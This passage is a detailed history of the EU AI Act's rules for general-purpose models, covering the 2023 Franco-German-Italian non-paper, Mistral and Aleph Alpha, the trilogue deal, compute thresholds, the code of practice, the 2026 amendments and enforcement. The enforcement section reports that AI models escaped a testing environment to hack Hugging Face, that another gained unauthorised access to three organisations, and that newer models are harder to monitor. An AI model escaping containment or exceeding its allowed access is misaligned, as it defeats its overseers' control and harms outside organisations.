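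These companies and the three governments wanted somewhat different things. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's because it thought the Council's would label too many harmless systems high-risk. It concentrated on removing particular duties, such as the use of independent experts. Google was willing to accept a distinction between the most capable models and the rest. But the companies agreed with the governments that risk lies mainly in applications, and they had many opportunities to tell the Commission so. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn, and 84 of them were with companies and trade associations.

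American companies also stood to gain from the non-paper, which makes it harder to present it as a defence of Europe against them. None of this proves that American lobbying produced it.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha after the deal

The prospect of binding rules did not stop investors from funding Mistral. The company raised €105 million in June 2023, the month Parliament voted for its strict Article 28b, and confirmed a further €385 million in December, just after the negotiators reached their deal. The American firm Andreessen Horowitz led the December round, which valued Mistral at about $2 billion although it had no commercial product. The investors had presumably agreed the terms before they knew the outcome of the talks, when strict rules were still possible, so the round is little evidence of how they viewed the final rules.

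Both companies also soon indicated that they could operate under the Act, although their survival had featured prominently in the dispute. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine" after significant improvements at the end. The companies had lobbied to change the earlier drafts, so these remarks do not show that those drafts would have been harmless. Mensch also continued to oppose some provisions, and said the Act should not force him to reveal business secrets.

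In February 2024, Mistral announced an agreement with Microsoft. According to Henshall in TIME, Microsoft could offer Mistral's models to its customers, and Mistral got access to Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft also invested €15 million, about 4% of what Mistral had raised in December. The reaction was angry because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been preparing the deal during the AI Act talks. He reported that many people involved had seen the large American companies lobby less towards the end of the talks, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

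Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law. In the French Assemblée nationale, a member asked the minister about Mistral's retreat from open source, which had upset the country's digital sector. The timing was awkward for the French government. But the suspicion that Mistral acted as a front is unproven, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. The partnership is better evidence that Mistral lacked computing power and customers than that it was acting for Microsoft.

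In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l’occasion de l’ouverture du Hub*, a speech at the opening of Google's AI centre in Paris, Le Maire (2024) urged Europe to innovate before regulating. But he put lack of investment first among Europe's weaknesses. He said AI required tens of billions of euros, which Europe's banks could not provide, and proposed a common European capital market as the remedy.

Mistral has since grown mainly by finding capital and computing power. In 2025, it announced a plan with the American chipmaker Nvidia to build data centres in France, which Macron called a "game changer" (The American Bazaar, 2025). That September, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply a month earlier. France has not lost Mistral, though the company might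 have grown faster without the rules.

Aleph Alpha fared worse. According to MyBusinessFuture, a business website, it had $500 million in funding and customers such as the German armed forces, but stopped competing to build large models. It now sells PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public agencies run AI models and comply with the law. The website attributes the change to the budgets of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which no European company could match. Aleph Alpha introduced PhariaAI in 2024, before the duties on models applied and after Andrulis had called the Act fine. The coming rules may have played some part, but there is no good evidence that they did. The Act may have helped the new business a little, since customers who must comply with it have a reason to buy compliance software.

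The record of the two companies fits a shortage of money and computing power better than it fits the predictions about regulation. However, it cannot show how many start-ups were never founded or how many investors went elsewhere.

### What the governments have asked for since

The French government has continued to ask for lighter rules, but has moved away from the 2023 dispute. In a speech at the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025, Macron promised to simplify European regulation and "synchronize with the rest of the world" (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). His examples were authorisations and clinical trials, and he said nothing about duties for model developers. He spent much more of the speech on €109 billion of planned investment in France, nuclear electricity for data centres, and persuading European companies to buy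 European AI.

In November 2025, France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The request concerned companies that build and use AI for purposes such as recruitment, not the developers of the underlying models. In 2023, both governments had wanted the law to focus on those uses. There is little public evidence that France, Germany or Italy has tried again to replace the obligations on model developers with self-regulation, but the record is sparse for 2026, and for Italy it is sparse throughout the period.

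Aleph Alpha's own requests have changed in a similar way. In its July 2026 entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), the company asked for a practical German law to implement the Act, with little bureaucracy and clear supervisory authorities, and for the Act to be applied the same way in every member state.

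## The compromise of December 2023 and how it has been applied

On 19 November 2023, the day after the three governments circulated their non-paper, the Commission proposed a compromise. According to DLA Piper, the Commission replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and defined general-purpose AI systems separately. All developers would have to keep technical documentation, such as a model card, up to date, and codes of practice would cover at least the transparency duties. The Commission took the ideas of model cards and codes from the non-paper, but wanted them to help implement legal obligations rather than replace them.

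In a working document of 24 November, Parliament's negotiators accepted codes of practice in principle, provided that the codes complemented transparency rules for every model and that small companies, civil society and academics drafted them. But a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the Spanish presidency did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament wanted to require basic information from all developers, and to set binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The day after the meeting, the presidency asked the ambassadors for a new mandate, presumably because it could not offer more under its existing one.

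### The presidency's text of 28 November

The Council of the EU note of 28 November contains the draft articles that were missing in October. The presidency assured the ambassadors that these articles involved "only very limited obligations", but they would require every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, document it, and inform the companies that built on it. Developers would also need a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content, and machine-readable marks on the model's output.

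A model would be classed as having systemic risk if its training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The AI Office could add other models. Developers of these models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

The compromise conceded points of detail to the three governments. A footnote to the documentation requirement reads "Add a recital referring to the possibility to use model cards." Recitals are not binding, so model cards, the only instrument the non-paper would have made mandatory, became an optional format. The documentation had to cover the number of parameters, the origin of the training data and the computing power used, which is much more than the three governments had asked for.

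The presidency gave codes of practice a stronger role. If the Commission approved a code, a developer that followed it would have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities would treat it as compliant unless they could show otherwise. A developer that did not follow a code could prove compliance by other means, including "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". However, the Commission could fine a developer without waiting for repeated breaches. Fines would be possible only after a grace period, provisionally one year from the publication of the necessary implementing acts. The maximum fine had not yet been set and appeared as "[X]%" of worldwide turnover. The Commission could also have a dangerous model withdrawn or recalled.

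The ambassadors discussed the text on 1 December. France still wanted what Table.Media calls "regulated self-regulation", but the presidency said it was confident it could bring all three governments back under the Council's mandate.

### The deal of 6 to 8 December

The final trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators paused. By then they had settled the rules for models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which draws on a document seen by Euractiv, reports that the negotiators kept the tiers but lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the presidency's figure. The number of business users became one of several criteria the AI Office could consider, instead of automatically placing a model in the upper tier. The compromise exempted most open-source models from most of the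 duties.

The negotiators met again on the morning of Friday 8 December to deal with police use of AI, and reached a full agreement shortly before midnight. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models, while the Council had the upper hand on security. Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition, for example. It is hard to show that Parliament traded concessions on policing for the model rules, because it had secured those rules a day earlier. Still, the outcome looks like an exchange, and Tudorache had said in November that the disputes were interlinked.

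### How the three governments came round

France, Germany and Italy kept reservations about the deal through January 2024, while officials turned the political agreement into a finished text. France, the most determined of the three, wanted more protection for trade secrets and thought the compute threshold was too low. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, refused to reopen the text and offered the governments a package to accept or reject.

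Germany gave way first, on 30 January, when Wissing announced that it would vote in favour and pointed to improvements for small and medium-sized companies. That left France with little chance of stopping the law. By 2023 figures, France and Italy together had 28.48% of the EU's population, so to block it they would have needed at least two more states with over 6.5% between them. France dropped its reservation on the condition that the EU applied the law in a way that protected business secrets and did not overburden companies. On 2 February, the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text.

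Parliament then approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August. The rules on AI models hardly changed after December, so the vote count in the Council and the settled text probably did more to end the resistance than any new concession.

### Duties and fines in the final law

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the model rules as they now stand. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

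- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office and national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, but the copyright duties do. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with an exception for open-source models. Neither exception covers models with systemic risk.

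Article 55 adds heavier obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, but only until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Act does not include the November reference to self-regulatory instruments.

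Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access to a model.

### Where the threshold falls

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in just under 12 days at full capacity.

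For language models, a common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts it in the upper tier of the final law, but well below the 10^26 of the November text. To reach 10^26, the same model would need about 83 trillion tokens. With 70 billion parameters and the original 15 trillion tokens, the total is only 6.3 × 10^24, and the model stays in the lower tier.

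Lowering the compute threshold from the presidency's 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 meant that it covered more models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which had prompted much of the debate, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the presidency's threshold. GPT-4 would probably have entered the upper tier anyway because of its business users. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which also falls between the two thresholds.

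As in the October plan, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission, now within two weeks, and can try to prove that its model is an exception. The Commission can also still designate models below the threshold. These safeguards only partly answer the industry objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, because most providers will rely on the threshold alone.

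### What the three governments gained and lost

| | October plan | Non-paper | 28 November text | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | All foundation models, with more duties above a compute threshold not yet set; large general-purpose systems | All foundation models, in one tier | All general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^26 FLOP or from 10,000 business users | All general-purpose models, with open-source exemptions; more duties above 10^25 FLOP or after designation |
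| Testing | Benchmarks for all; outside red-teaming and independent checks for the most capable | Bias studies and red-teaming as possible contents of a model card | Standardised evaluation for all; no separate duty to red-team | Standardised evaluation and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk |
| Route to compliance | Legal duties, with a voluntary code for the most capable models | Model cards and a code of conduct | Approved code, with a presumption of conformity, or other adequate means | Code until a harmonised standard exists, or other adequate means; only the standard gives a presumption of conformity |
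| Sanctions | Suspension of a model as a last resort | None at first; possible after repeated uncorrected breaches | Fines of up to "[X]%" of turnover; withdrawal or recall | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |

The governments lost on the principle, because the EU regulates models as well as uses, in two tiers and with penalties set in advance. They did better on the basic tier, which is lighter than in the November text. Smaller developers have no legal duty to evaluate their models by standardised methods, although they must document any testing they do. The duty to mark generated content moved to the providers of finished systems. A European start-up with many business customers also no longer enters the upper tier automatically, which may have mattered more to Mistral than anything in the non-paper about model cards.

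Model cards themselves nearly disappeared from the Act. A recital encourages their use, but only by developers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

The governments also got something close to their observation period. The duties for models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Companies became liable to fines after that year regardless of what had happened during it, whereas the non-paper would have made sanctions depend on that.

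### The code of practice and the Commission's guidelines

Independent experts wrote the code of practice with contributions from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form, which is the closest equivalent to the model card that the non-paper proposed in 2023.

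The third chapter is much more demanding. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter also brings back some of the October plan, since providers should normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

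The Commission published the first list of the code's signatories in August 2025. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, were not on the list. Companies may refuse to sign, but the Act still applies to them, so Meta has to show the Commission how else it complies.

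The code also lacks the legal effect that the presidency had planned for it in November 2023. Parliament's research service notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. Signatories therefore have a practical advantage, but no guarantee that they will be treated as compliant.

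In July 2025, the Commission also issued guidelines on which models the rules cover. It would generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and could generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. By the formula above, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens just reaches 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines left the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

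### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main dispute was over high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, rather than the model rules. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that this disagreement stalled talks on the amendments in April.

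The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. The core duties for models and the 10^25 threshold stayed in place, and the AI Office's role grew. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same provider, or one in the same group, made both the system and the model it is built on.

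By August 2026 the rules for models were enforceable and the EU had postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses, almost the opposite of what the non-paper proposed.

The upper tier has gradually come to cover more models because the threshold has not changed. In December 2023, few models were above 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The Commission can raise the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if technical progress makes it outdated. The text from 30 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

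### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

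Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

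The Commission demanded information about the incidents from both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. In November it asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the AI Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

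It is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face case. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that calls the case a murky area, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But the exemption may not settle the question, because Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from "development" as well as from release and use. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts may have to decide how the exemption and Article 55 apply together.

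Capacity is also a problem, since the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Axel Voss, who had rejected the non-paper in 2023 as too weak, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

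As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open them before the end of the month.
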